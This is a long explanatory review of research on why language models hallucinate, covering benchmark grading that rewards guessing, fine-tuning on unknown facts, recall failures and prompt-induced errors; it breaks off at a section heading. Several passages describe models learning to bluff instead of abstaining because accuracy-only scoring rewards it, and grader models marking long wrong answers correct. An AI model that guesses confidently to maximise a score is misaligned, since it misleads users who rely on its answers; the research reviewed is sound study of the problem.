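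Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model that comes close to this minimum error rate. The model memorises every answer it has seen. When it hasn't seen the answer to a question, it abstains exactly as often as the training text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. Missing knowledge explains why the answer it picks is usually wrong, but not how often it answers, which it copies from the text. Haiku's guess of "Pickleball" outside an assistant conversation fits this description.

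Models can also make errors when they aren't missing a fact. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each model suits the task, which is harder because models read multi-letter tokens instead of letters. Other sources of error they list are mistakes copied from the training data, unusual questions, and problems such as decryption that no efficient program can solve. All of these help explain why a model answers incorrectly instead of correctly.

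Some researchers have concluded from arguments like these that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues reply that it is inevitable only for calibrated base models. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer the questions it covers, say "I don't know" to the rest, and never hallucinate. It would imitate human text poorly, but a finished assistant doesn't have to imitate human text well. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, makes the same point and adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because nobody can answer some real questions. If models can always abstain, the remaining question is why post-training doesn't teach them to do it more often.

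### What accuracy-only grading rewards

Kalai and colleagues propose that models answer rather than abstain because the tests used to evaluate them reward guessing. Accuracy-only grading gives one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. Answering therefore scores better on average whenever p is above zero, even if the answer is a randomly guessed birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being correct.

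A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose the test-setter wants an answer only when the model is more than t confident. A correct answer still earns 1 and an abstention 0, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 60% confident would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. Under accuracy-only grading it would expect +0.6 from the same answer and should give it. (The preprint gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but that is a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

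| Confidence threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy only) | 0 | +0.6 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | abstain |

For any fixed t, the expected score rises with p, so the best answer to give is always the one most likely to be correct. Changing the penalty therefore affects whether a model should answer or abstain, but not which answer it should give. If a model thinks "Sydney" is more likely than "Canberra", it should either say "Sydney" or admit that it isn't sure, depending on t.

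Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold and the penalty in each question's instructions, as some human exams do. They argue that if the penalty is unstated, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and no single model will be best for every penalty. If the threshold is stated, one model can be best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence exceeds the stated figure, which they call behavioural calibration.

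### How common the grading is

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 to see how widespread accuracy-only grading was. Eight came from HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, two leaderboards that collect other people's tests. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Nine of the ten used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know".

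The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. But its rubric gives 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer. Kalai and colleagues add that models used as graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, which further rewards bluffing.

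The ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed are a small sample. The wider HELM collection has hundreds of tests, and some accept "I don't know", including one on social bias where that is often the correct answer. But developers advertise their models with the well-known tests. Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, reported results on several of the ten. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few hallucination tests can't offset this. A model that always guesses will score higher on most of the tests people look at than an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure.

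"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also argues that giving models a search engine doesn't solve the problem. Search can supply missing facts, but when it doesn't turn up a confident answer, accuracy-only grading still rewards a guess.

### Is there evidence that grading causes guessing?

The mathematics shows what a test-taker should do to maximise its score, but it doesn't show that any model learned to guess for this reason. For that to happen, the score has to influence training, either directly as a reward or through developers' choices about which version to release, and the model has to respond by abstaining less. Kalai and colleagues write only that optimising for such benchmarks "may therefore foster hallucinations", and their preprint reports no experiment that trains a model under different grading rules.

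The version that *Nature* published in 2026 adds tests of four frontier models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, under different instructions about abstaining. These tests can show that instructions change a finished model's behaviour, but not which grading rule led to its behaviour without those instructions, because the training is the same in every condition.

AbstentionBench, released by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues in 2025, gives more direct evidence about the effect of training. Its 20 datasets include questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. They found that extra training in reasoning made models' abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where that training concentrates. We would expect this result from the grading argument, because developers often reward a reasoning model only for a correct final answer. But reasoning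 training also changes which problems a model sees and how much it writes before answering, and either change could reduce abstention on its own.

A cleaner test would train two copies of one model on the same questions and change only the reward. Mehul Damani and colleagues did something close to this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). They added a reward for stating a confidence that matched the model's actual accuracy, and reported better calibration than with a right-or-wrong reward alone. This supports the claim that models respond to how developers grade them in training, although the study measured stated confidence rather than abstention. It doesn't show how much of the guessing in today's models comes from accuracy-only grading, because changing the reward could also reduce guessing with another cause.

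Haiku abstained when asked about Michael Batkin and Josh Batson, which is evidence that models are not always in what Kalai and colleagues call "test-taking" mode. Anthropic must have made abstaining worthwhile somewhere in Haiku's post-training, regardless of what public benchmarks reward. Accuracy-only grading seems to be one of several pressures, and its strength probably differs between developers.

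Grading also can't explain every contrast between answering and abstaining. Haiku had gone through the same training when it answered about Karpathy as when it abstained about Batson, so by Lipton's difference condition the grading rule can't explain why it responded differently, though the known-entity features can. Grading could explain a difference between two models, or between the model as it is and as it would have been under another reward.

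### Learning from answers the model did not know

The second explanation concerns supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example questions with good answers. Suppose an annotator who knows or has looked up the answer to "Where is Benedict located?" writes "Hubbard County", but the model has no information about Benedict. The example then trains the model to name a specific place without any basis for choosing it. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, and others conjectured that many such examples would teach a model to make factual claims whether or not it had the information.

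Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model that is now several generations old. Their questions, built from Wikidata, covered 12 kinds of fact, such as where a place is. To find out what the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of four worked examples and recorded both the model's most likely answer and 16 answers drawn with some randomness. They used the results to sort the questions into four categories.

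| Category | How the model answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | most likely answer always correct | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | most likely answer sometimes correct | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | correct only among the random draws | 17% |
| Unknown | never correct | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size that contained different proportions of Unknown facts, always with the true answer as the label. The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. If they stopped training when accuracy on a separate development set peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the Unknown examples, and including those examples had done almost no harm. After 50 passes, the model had learned all of them, and the more of them the dataset contained, the less accurate the model was on new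 questions.

A simple linear formula described the results well:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K is the share of the dataset made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the corresponding share for Unknown facts. The formula accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy. With a dataset that is half Unknown, learning all of those examples should cost about 4.2 points. The measured drop between early stopping and 50 passes was also 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

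When Gekhman and colleagues trained a model only on Unknown examples, it also got worse at recalling facts it had known well. Its accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% by the end of training. Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of fact that were not in the training data. For example, training on the locations of unfamiliar places made the model worse at saying who founded an organisation. Gekhman and colleagues took this wider drop as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without grounds.

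However, these experiments don't show what makes models answer rather than abstain, because the fine-tuned models answered every test question, whatever the proportion of Unknown examples. Every additional error therefore replaced a correct answer rather than an abstention.

A smaller experiment in the same paper does bear on abstaining. Gekhman and colleagues took the dataset that was half Unknown and replaced the label of every Unknown example with "I don't know". They report how many test questions the model then answered and how accurate those answers were. Multiplying the two gives the outcomes for every 100 test questions:

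| Labels on Unknown examples | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true answers | stopped early | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | stopped early | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| true answers | 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

The questions and the model were the same, and only the labels on half the examples differed, so this is direct causal evidence that demonstrations affect whether a model abstains. With early stopping, relabelling removed about 35 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 7 correct ones. The model had evidently learned something about which questions it couldn't answer, because abstaining at random would have removed wrong and correct answers in proportion to how many it gave of each.

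Gekhman and colleagues cite supporting evidence from a 2024 study by Katie Kang and colleagues, who found that when a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, its reply resembles the replies its fine-tuning data gave to questions it didn't know the answer to. The model states a confident fact if those replies were confident facts, and admits ignorance if they were admissions of ignorance.

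The relabelling result comes from a single model and from short questions of a few fixed types. It shows that replacing factual answers with "I don't know" increases abstention, but it doesn't establish that the factual answers had taught the model to guess, because a base model prompted with questions and answers already tends to answer. Training a third copy on known facts alone and counting how often it abstained would help separate these two explanations.

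### Learned guessing or damaged knowledge?

If learning unknown facts teaches a model a habit of guessing, the subject of those facts shouldn't matter. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tests this prediction and compares the guessing explanation with two others, in which new facts either use up a limited storage capacity or interfere with similar facts already stored.

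They first repeated the earlier result with newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. The smaller Qwen model's accuracy on well-known facts kept out of training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unknown facts. When they trained it only on known facts, this accuracy stayed at about 96%, so fine-tuning by itself did not cause the drop.

Next they invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both sets completely. With a million invented places, its accuracy on real places fell by up to 39 points after training on the name-like set, and by between 0 and 4 points after training on the random identifiers.

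Intermediate cases fit the pattern. Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with fragments of random identifiers, which made the names progressively less like those of real cities. Before any fine-tuning, they measured this resemblance as the cosine similarity between the model's internal activity for the invented names and for real cities, where 1 means the same direction.

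| Invented names (10,000 facts) | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| name-like throughout | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the losses by interference. If the model's internal activity for "Bergadena" resembles its activity for "Milan", then training it to link Bergadena with Greece also strengthens its link between Milan and Greece. After enough such training, the model places Milan in Greece instead of Italy. A general habit of guessing would not produce this pattern of losses, since all four sets gave the model equally good practice at stating facts it had lacked. A simple shortage of storage would not produce it either, since a million random identifiers should fill the storage as fast as a million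 plausible names.

In the earlier paper, Gekhman and colleagues decided against using invented facts because they worried that a model might treat them differently from real ones. This objection applies especially to random identifiers, since nothing like them appears in ordinary questions about cities. A model might learn to guess when it sees an odd string without changing its behaviour on ordinary names. The graded results make this less likely to be the full explanation, but they don't rule it out. Interference also has to account for the damage that spread to other kinds of fact in the 2024 experiments, but the invented places tested only one relation, from a place to its country.

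Even if interference explains all of the lost accuracy, the guessing hypothesis could still explain why models don't abstain. Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Their experiments don't track how often the model says "I don't know", and a model that already answers every question can't become more willing to answer. The interference result therefore weakens Gekhman and colleagues' explanation of the lost accuracy, but not the finding of their relabelling experiment, in which the model went from answering every question to answering 59% of them.

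## Why did the model give this answer rather than the true one?

A model trained to abstain can still give wrong answers. The copy of PaLM 2-S that Gekhman and colleagues trained to say "I don't know" still got about 22 of every 100 test questions wrong and about 36 right. It answered in both cases, so the fact that it didn't abstain can't explain why the 22 answers were wrong.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, illustrate the problem with a question about which well-known band made its debut at a club called the Boardwalk. The correct answer is Oasis. If a model names another band, the cause could be any of the following:

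- The model never encoded the fact. Its training text may have lacked it, or the model may have been too small to retain it.
- The model encoded the fact but can't recall it from this question. It might still be able to say where Oasis played their first gig.
- The model can answer this question, but a stronger association or something in the prompt overrides the true answer.

The reply looks the same in each case, so finding the cause takes more evidence. One correct answer in a suitable setting is good evidence that a model has encoded a fact. Showing that it hasn't is harder, because some untried prompt might still elicit the fact. To show that something overrode the true answer, an investigator has to see the model answer the same question correctly under slightly different conditions.

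### How a model retrieves a fact

On a common account of retrieval, a model's lower layers add stored information about the subject of a question to the activity at the position of the subject's name. Attention heads in the higher layers then extract the requested detail and carry it to the position where the model writes its answer. Ferrando and colleagues found that some of these extraction heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones.

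*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes "knowledge enrichment hallucinations", where the lower layers supply too little information about the subject, from "answer extraction hallucinations", where attention in the higher layers extracts the wrong detail.

If the model never encoded the fact, it has nothing relevant to add at the subject's name. A recall failure could arise at either stage. For example, the model may store the gig with its information about Oasis, and a question that mentions only the Boardwalk may not retrieve it. An override can happen as late as the final scores, where the true answer scores high but another token scores higher.

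The useful quantity for this comparison is the wrong token's score minus the true token's score. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, divide this difference among the features of Gemma 2 9B. Feature i contributes

C_i = s_i × d_i · (u_wrong − u_correct),

where s_i is how active the feature is, d_i is its direction, and u_wrong and u_correct are the vectors that the model uses to turn its final activity into scores for the two tokens. Out of 131,072 features, they keep the 100 with the largest contributions.

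A feature with a positive contribution need not both promote the wrong token and suppress the correct one, although Chen and colleagues write that it does. For example, a feature that adds 3 to the wrong token's score and 2 to the correct token's score promotes both, but its contribution is 1. The measure also doesn't identify the cause of the error. The correct token can score too low because the model lacks the fact, because the question doesn't lead the model to recall it, or because something else outweighs it.

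### Testing whether a fact is missing or out of reach

Calderon and colleagues ask about each fact in several ways to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it has but can't recall. One of their facts comes from the Wikipedia article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson.

Two tests check whether a model has encoded this fact. In one, the model reads the article's opening up to the words "along with bassist" and continues the text. In the other, it reads the same passage without the unfinished sentence, then answers a question asking for the bassist's name. Both tests closely resemble the text in which the fact probably first appeared in the model's training data, and neither passage contains the answer.

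Four more questions, given without the passage, test whether the model knows the fact. Two ask directly for the bassist. The other two work in reverse, asking which band Paterson formed with the three musicians from Friends Again. In each direction, one question is worded closely to the article and the other is more conversational.

The model answers every question eight times, and another language model marks the answers. The grade for question q is

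g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers),

and the model passes if its grade is above 0.5. The two definitions follow:

- A model encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tests.
- A model knows a fact if it passes all four questions.

Calderon and colleagues use "thinking" to mean the text a model writes before its final answer. They always test encoding without thinking, because thinking might let the model work out a fact it hasn't stored. They test knowledge both with and without thinking. Combining the results gives five profiles.

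| Profile | Encodes the fact | Knows it without thinking | Knows it with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not needed |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

A model could in principle know a fact without thinking yet fail both encoding tests. Such cases made up fewer than 0.5% of facts, and Calderon and colleagues attribute them to noise or marking errors.

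The grade excludes abstentions and answers too vague to mark. Such replies were rare, perhaps partly because the prompts asked only for a concise answer. The study therefore compares wrong answers with correct ones and has little bearing on why models don't abstain.

The definitions make recall failures look more common than wrong answers to single questions would suggest. A fact counts as encoded after one success, but as not known if the model fails any of the four questions. If a model had a 92% chance of passing each question, independently of the others, it would count as knowing only 72% of the facts. In practice, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the effect is smaller.

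### How much models encode and fail to recall

The benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts. Each has ten questions: the six already described and multiple-choice versions of the last four. Calderon and colleagues ran 13 models from the GPT, Gemini and Gemma families and collected more than 4 million answers.

Frontier models at the time of the study, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 25–33% of them, according to the paper's introduction (its results section gives 26–34%). With thinking, they still failed to recall 11–12%. Recall failures accounted for more than 70% of the facts that GPT-5.2 failed to produce, and a larger share for stronger models.

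Missing facts were a much bigger problem in smaller models. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. Recall failures became more common as encoding improved across the family, peaking at 40% without thinking. A model can only fail to recall a fact it has encoded, and the smallest version had encoded at most 15% of the facts, so the increase doesn't mean that larger models are worse at recall.

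Some of the apparent recall failures may be missing facts. The passages in the encoding tests are about 100 words long, and a model might use their clues to guess a fact it hasn't stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a language model select facts that were hard to guess from the passage. Other failures may come from faulty questions. The researchers manually checked 50 facts on which three of four leading models had failed and found 3 errors, so faulty questions probably explain only a few of the failures.

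The choice of source matters more. Calderon and colleagues took their facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles because developers very probably train on Wikipedia. They also discarded any fact if a web search suggested that one of its questions had more than one answer. Models had ample opportunity to learn the remaining facts, so the 95–98% figure is unlikely to hold for a private person's birthday or a junior researcher's publications. Such facts may appear once in the training text or not at all, and the bound that Kalai and colleagues proved makes missing knowledge a much more likely explanation for errors about them.

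### Rare facts and reversed questions

Researchers have usually explained errors about obscure subjects by saying that models don't retain rare facts. To test this, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. The results for Gemini 3 Pro without thinking were:

| Facts from | Encoded | Recalled, if encoded | Encoded and recalled |
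|---|---|---|---|
| most-viewed pages | 99.5% | 84.6% | 84.2% |
| least-viewed pages | 94.5% | 63.3% | 59.8% |

The last column multiplies the other two. If the model had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones but still recalled them at the same rate, the gap of about 24 points would have shrunk by only about 3 points. The model encoded nearly all the facts in both groups, so by Lipton's difference condition, encoding does little to explain why it gets rare facts wrong and popular ones right. Differences in recall explain most of the gap. For small models such as the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, encoding differed much more between the two groups.

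The direction of the question also affects recall. Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A. In WikiProfile, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but both reverse questions for only 74%. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions.

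This difference mostly disappeared when models could choose from four options. Reverse questions were then easier than direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models associate the two names in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

Their conclusion about both directions goes a little further than the evidence. A multiple-choice question names Oasis, so the model could choose correctly using the link it learned from Oasis to the Boardwalk, even if it had no link from the Boardwalk to Oasis. But the result does show that the model had stored something that would answer the question and failed to use it when asked the open question, so "the model never learned it" would be the wrong explanation.

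### What thinking recovers

Calderon and colleagues also found that in models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but couldn't recall directly. It recovered at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

It helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts rose by 20.1 points for the least-viewed pages and 11.3 points for the most-viewed. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

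These gains are surprising because the questions don't call for reasoning in several steps. Calderon and colleagues considered whether thinking only makes a model's answers more varied, so that at least one is more likely to be right. If so, more questions would get at least one correct answer in eight tries, but the model wouldn't become consistently correct. The models trained to think did become more consistent. But when they prompted the larger Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, at least one correct answer became more likely and consistent success became less likely, as greater variety would produce.

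If thinking worked by letting the model infer the answer from related facts, it should also help with facts the model hasn't encoded, but it helped much less with those. Calderon and colleagues concede that this evidence isn't decisive, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. They still think the simplest explanation is that thinking helps with recall, because the questions are so simple. In a separate 2026 study, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, attributing the gains to additional computation and to related facts that prime the answer.

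### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model can also give a wrong answer to a question it usually gets right. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to find such cases. The study used base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, and two collections of short factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

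They first asked the model each question six times, after three worked examples. One reply was the model's most likely answer, and the other five involved some randomness. They classed the model as ignorant of the correct answer if none of the six replies contained it, and as knowing it if all six did. They set aside the remaining questions, which made up 3–5% of the total.

Next they repeated the questions that the model knew, with different text in front. One version told the model to be completely accurate. Another wrapped the question in the words of an invented persona. A third described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test and needing only half marks to pass. It contained deliberate typing errors and hinted that Bob was the weaker student. The last put three unrelated questions with false answers before the real one. The table gives the range across the three models.

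| Text before the question | Known answers lost, TriviaQA | Known answers lost, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| instruction to be accurate | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| persona | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice and Bob | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| three false answers | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, left out the false answers and added prompts that resemble ordinary requests to an assistant. With these prompts, the models wrongly answered between 3.7% and 10.6% of the questions they knew the answers to. Across all the paper's conditions, the figure ranged from about 3% to 14%.

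Both papers found that the two groups of errors respond differently to attempts to correct them. In the 2024 paper, adding an instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors made despite knowledge, but never more than about 3% of the errors from ignorance. In the 2025 paper, steering the models' activity towards patterns typical of correct answers fixed 13–21% of the errors made despite knowledge and 5–7% of the errors from ignorance.

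These checks are less independent than they look. The errors despite knowledge were selected because the answer changed when the prompt changed, so we would expect almost any further change to restore the correct answer in some cases. Even so, a model can only return to the correct answer if it has that answer available, which is what the classification is meant to capture.

The "ignorance" group probably mixes missing facts with recall failures. A model that fails a question six times might still complete the matching Wikipedia sentence, and Calderon and colleagues would then say it had encoded the fact. Simhi and colleagues also set a lower bar for knowing a fact, requiring success on only one wording and in only one direction.

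The two research groups seem to disagree about how much wording matters because they measured different things. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference between formal and conversational versions of their questions. But they compared overall success rates, which stay the same if a new wording makes ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct. Simhi and colleagues started with questions the model reliably answered correctly, so they could see which ones it got wrong under a new prompt. A model's average accuracy can therefore be stable while its answers to particular questions depend on the rest of the prompt.

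### Wrong and confident

We might expect a model to lose a known answer mainly when it is close to undecided between two candidates. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, tested this by measuring how certain models were when they gave wrong answers to questions they knew. They used three measures:

- the probability of the answer's first token;
- the gap between that probability and the probability of the next most likely token;
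- semantic entropy, which groups several sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread.

They called an answer certain if it passed a threshold chosen to separate correct answers from wrong ones as well as possible. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain. In the *HACK* experiments, Simhi and colleagues used a wider set of everyday prompts and found a range of 9% to 43%, depending on the model, the questions and the measure.

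"Certain" can overstate the model's confidence in these answers. In one test of Mistral 7B, an answer counted as certain if its first token had a probability above 0.5, which made it more likely than all the alternatives combined. But in the version trained to follow instructions, about a fifth of the wrong answers had a probability of 0.9 or higher, so it is hard to call the model undecided in those cases.

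The confident errors were also more likely to recur when the prompt changed. On Natural Questions, with confidence measured by first-token probability, the sets of confident errors under two different prompts overlapped by an average of 26–41%, depending on the model. Randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 5–14%. This suggests that, in a given model, some wrong answers have a stable advantage over the true one, while others have an advantage only under a particular prompt.

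Faulty marking could create a similar pattern, because a model may switch confidently, and under many prompts, to a synonym that the marking scheme doesn't accept. Simhi and colleagues removed synonyms and near matches in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, which eliminated 10–45% of the apparent errors. For *HACK*, they checked 40 supposed errors by hand and found one that was essentially correct. Marking errors are therefore unlikely to explain most of the confident mistakes.

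### What pushes the true answer aside

One well-studied cause is a more common association that crowds out a rarer one. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) examines pairs of facts that share much of their wording but have different answers, where one fact appears more often in training than the other. Models tended to give the commoner fact's answer to both questions. The rate of such errors followed the formula

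R(P) = α × log(P / P_c),

where P is the popularity of the commoner fact relative to the rarer one, P_c is the level at which the effect begins, and α sets its strength. Under this formula, going from 10 times as common to 100 times adds as many errors as going from 100 times to 1,000. The paper gives formulas of the same shape for the length of the text and the size of the model. Larger models made more of these errors.

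The formula is hard to apply to an individual mistake by a commercial assistant. Real text states the same fact in many different ways, so nobody can count exactly how often each fact appeared in a model's training data. Overshadowing is also not always an override in the sense used here. If the more common fact prevented the model from learning the rarer one properly, the model may be unable to give the true answer under any prompt. An investigator would need to see the model give the true answer to another prompt before calling the error an override.

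False material in the prompt can also override a model's knowledge. In a 2024 experiment, the Simhi group placed three examples with false answers before each question. The false answers were close to the truth, such as "Helium" for the element with the symbol H, and none concerned the question that followed. With these examples, Mistral 7B failed to give 18.3% of its known TriviaQA answers, compared with 4.9% when the prompt told it to be accurate. The effect was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, which failed to give 10.6%, compared with 5.3%.

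Simhi and colleagues compare this to snowballing, in which one mistake leads to more. The model may instead be following a pattern. Base models continue whatever text they are given, and after three slightly wrong answers, another slightly wrong answer is a reasonable continuation. In either case, the model's stored knowledge has not changed, and the difference between the right and wrong answer comes from the prompt.

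In these experiments, the Alice and Bob story did much less harm than examples of wrong answers. The story contained typing errors and suggested that mistakes were acceptable, but with it the models missed only slightly more answers they knew than they did with an instruction to be accurate.

The errors under the instruction to be accurate are harder to explain, because that prompt contains nothing false or misleading. Some of them may occur because the prompt had only one worked example, while the test of knowledge had three. Repeating the test of knowledge with a single example would show how many errors come from this difference. For the remaining errors, saying that the true answer was "overridden" doesn't identify what overrode it.

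The questions affected also vary from model to model. When two models both knew the answers to a set of questions, they mostly got different ones wrong under the same prompt. If the errors came only from the questions' features, such as confusing wording, we would expect more overlap. What overrides the true answer seems to depend heavily on what each model has learned.

### Why this wrong answer and not another one?

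Even a full account of why a model missed the true answer may not explain why it gave one wrong answer rather than another. To explain that, the account has to cite something that favoured the answer the model gave over the other wrong answer.

If the model never encoded the fact, the reason it didn't give the true answer is largely separate from the reason it gave the answer it did. Haiku couldn't give Michael Batkin's real sport, if he has one, because it had no information about him, but that doesn't explain why it said pickleball rather than chess. The word "sport" in the prompt explains why it named a sport at all, and something else must have made it choose pickleball.

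If a stronger association overrode the true answer, that one cause can explain both why the model answered instead of abstaining and why its answer was wrong. When a common fact overrides a rare one, it supplies the wrong answer and displaces the true one. False examples in the prompt, by contrast, make a wrong answer more likely without determining which wrong answer the model gives.

In the errors that Simhi and colleagues print, each wrong answer is the same kind of thing as the true one and is related to it in theme. Asked for the technical term for a solid with five flat faces, Gemma 2 9B normally answered "pentahedron" but switched to "pentagon" when told to be accurate. Llama 3.1 8B changed Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox, and Mistral 7B moved the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. These examples suggest that the model had found the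 right topic but selected the wrong item within it, although there are too few of them to show how typical this is.

Replacing the correct token in the *HalluSAE* formula with a second wrong token, such as "reindeer", could also show which features favoured "Arctic fox" over it. A feature for Arctic animals might raise both scores equally and so contribute nothing to this comparison, even if it contributed a lot to the comparison with an unrelated answer.

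There is little evidence about why Haiku gave a false title for a paper by Karpathy, rather than abstaining or giving a true one. The experiments by Lindsey and colleagues explain why it answered, but they don't establish whether it had encoded the title of any real paper by Karpathy. It may have failed to give a true title because it had encoded none, or because it had encoded one but failed to recall it or overrode it. Recall failure is plausible because Calderon and colleagues found that models often store facts about less prominent subjects that a question alone doesn't elicit. But the high encoding rates come from larger, newer models answering questions about Wikipedia articles, and Haiku is a small model from 2024.

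Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku made a plausible guess, which would narrow the options to well-known deep learning papers but still leave many candidates. Karpathy co-authored "ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge", a 2015 paper whose title begins with the same word as the one Haiku gave. Haiku may have recalled the more famous ImageNet paper instead of the one he worked on, in which case its association between Karpathy and ImageNet would explain both why it missed a true title and why it chose this false one. Or Haiku may have had no link between Karpathy and any paper, and named one of the best-known papers in his field.

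## Do the two causes come apart in practice?

A strong link between Karpathy and ImageNet could explain both why Haiku answered and why it named the wrong paper. If most fabrications had a shared cause like this, we would expect models with similar knowledge to fabricate at similar rates. We would also expect making a model more willing to answer to change which facts it could state. Benchmarks that count abstentions separately from errors let us check the first prediction. Vladimir Kazei's experiments, which steered a small model towards and away from abstaining, provide evidence about the second.

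### Three rates and their denominators

Suppose a model gives C correct answers, W wrong answers and A abstentions on a test. Then

accuracy = C / (C + W + A),

abstention rate = A / (C + W + A),

hallucination rate = W / (W + A).

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, instead of abstaining, among those it did not answer correctly. Unless a model gets everything right, its accuracy does not mathematically limit this rate, so if the two rise or fall together, the reason lies in the models rather than the formula.

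Other writers use the same name for different fractions. In OpenAI's summary of their paper, Kalai and colleagues use it for the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. They compare two of OpenAI's small reasoning models on SimpleQA, and the last two rows below are calculated from their figures.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
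| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 54% | 76% |

For every 100 questions, o4-mini attempted 51 more than gpt-5-thinking-mini. It gave 2 more correct answers and 49 more wrong ones, so we can't explain its extra errors by its knowing fewer of the answers.

Similar accuracy doesn't prove that the models knew the same amount, because the more cautious model may have abstained on some questions it could have answered correctly. The table also doesn't show whether it abstained on the questions that o4-mini got wrong.

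### Similar knowledge, different willingness

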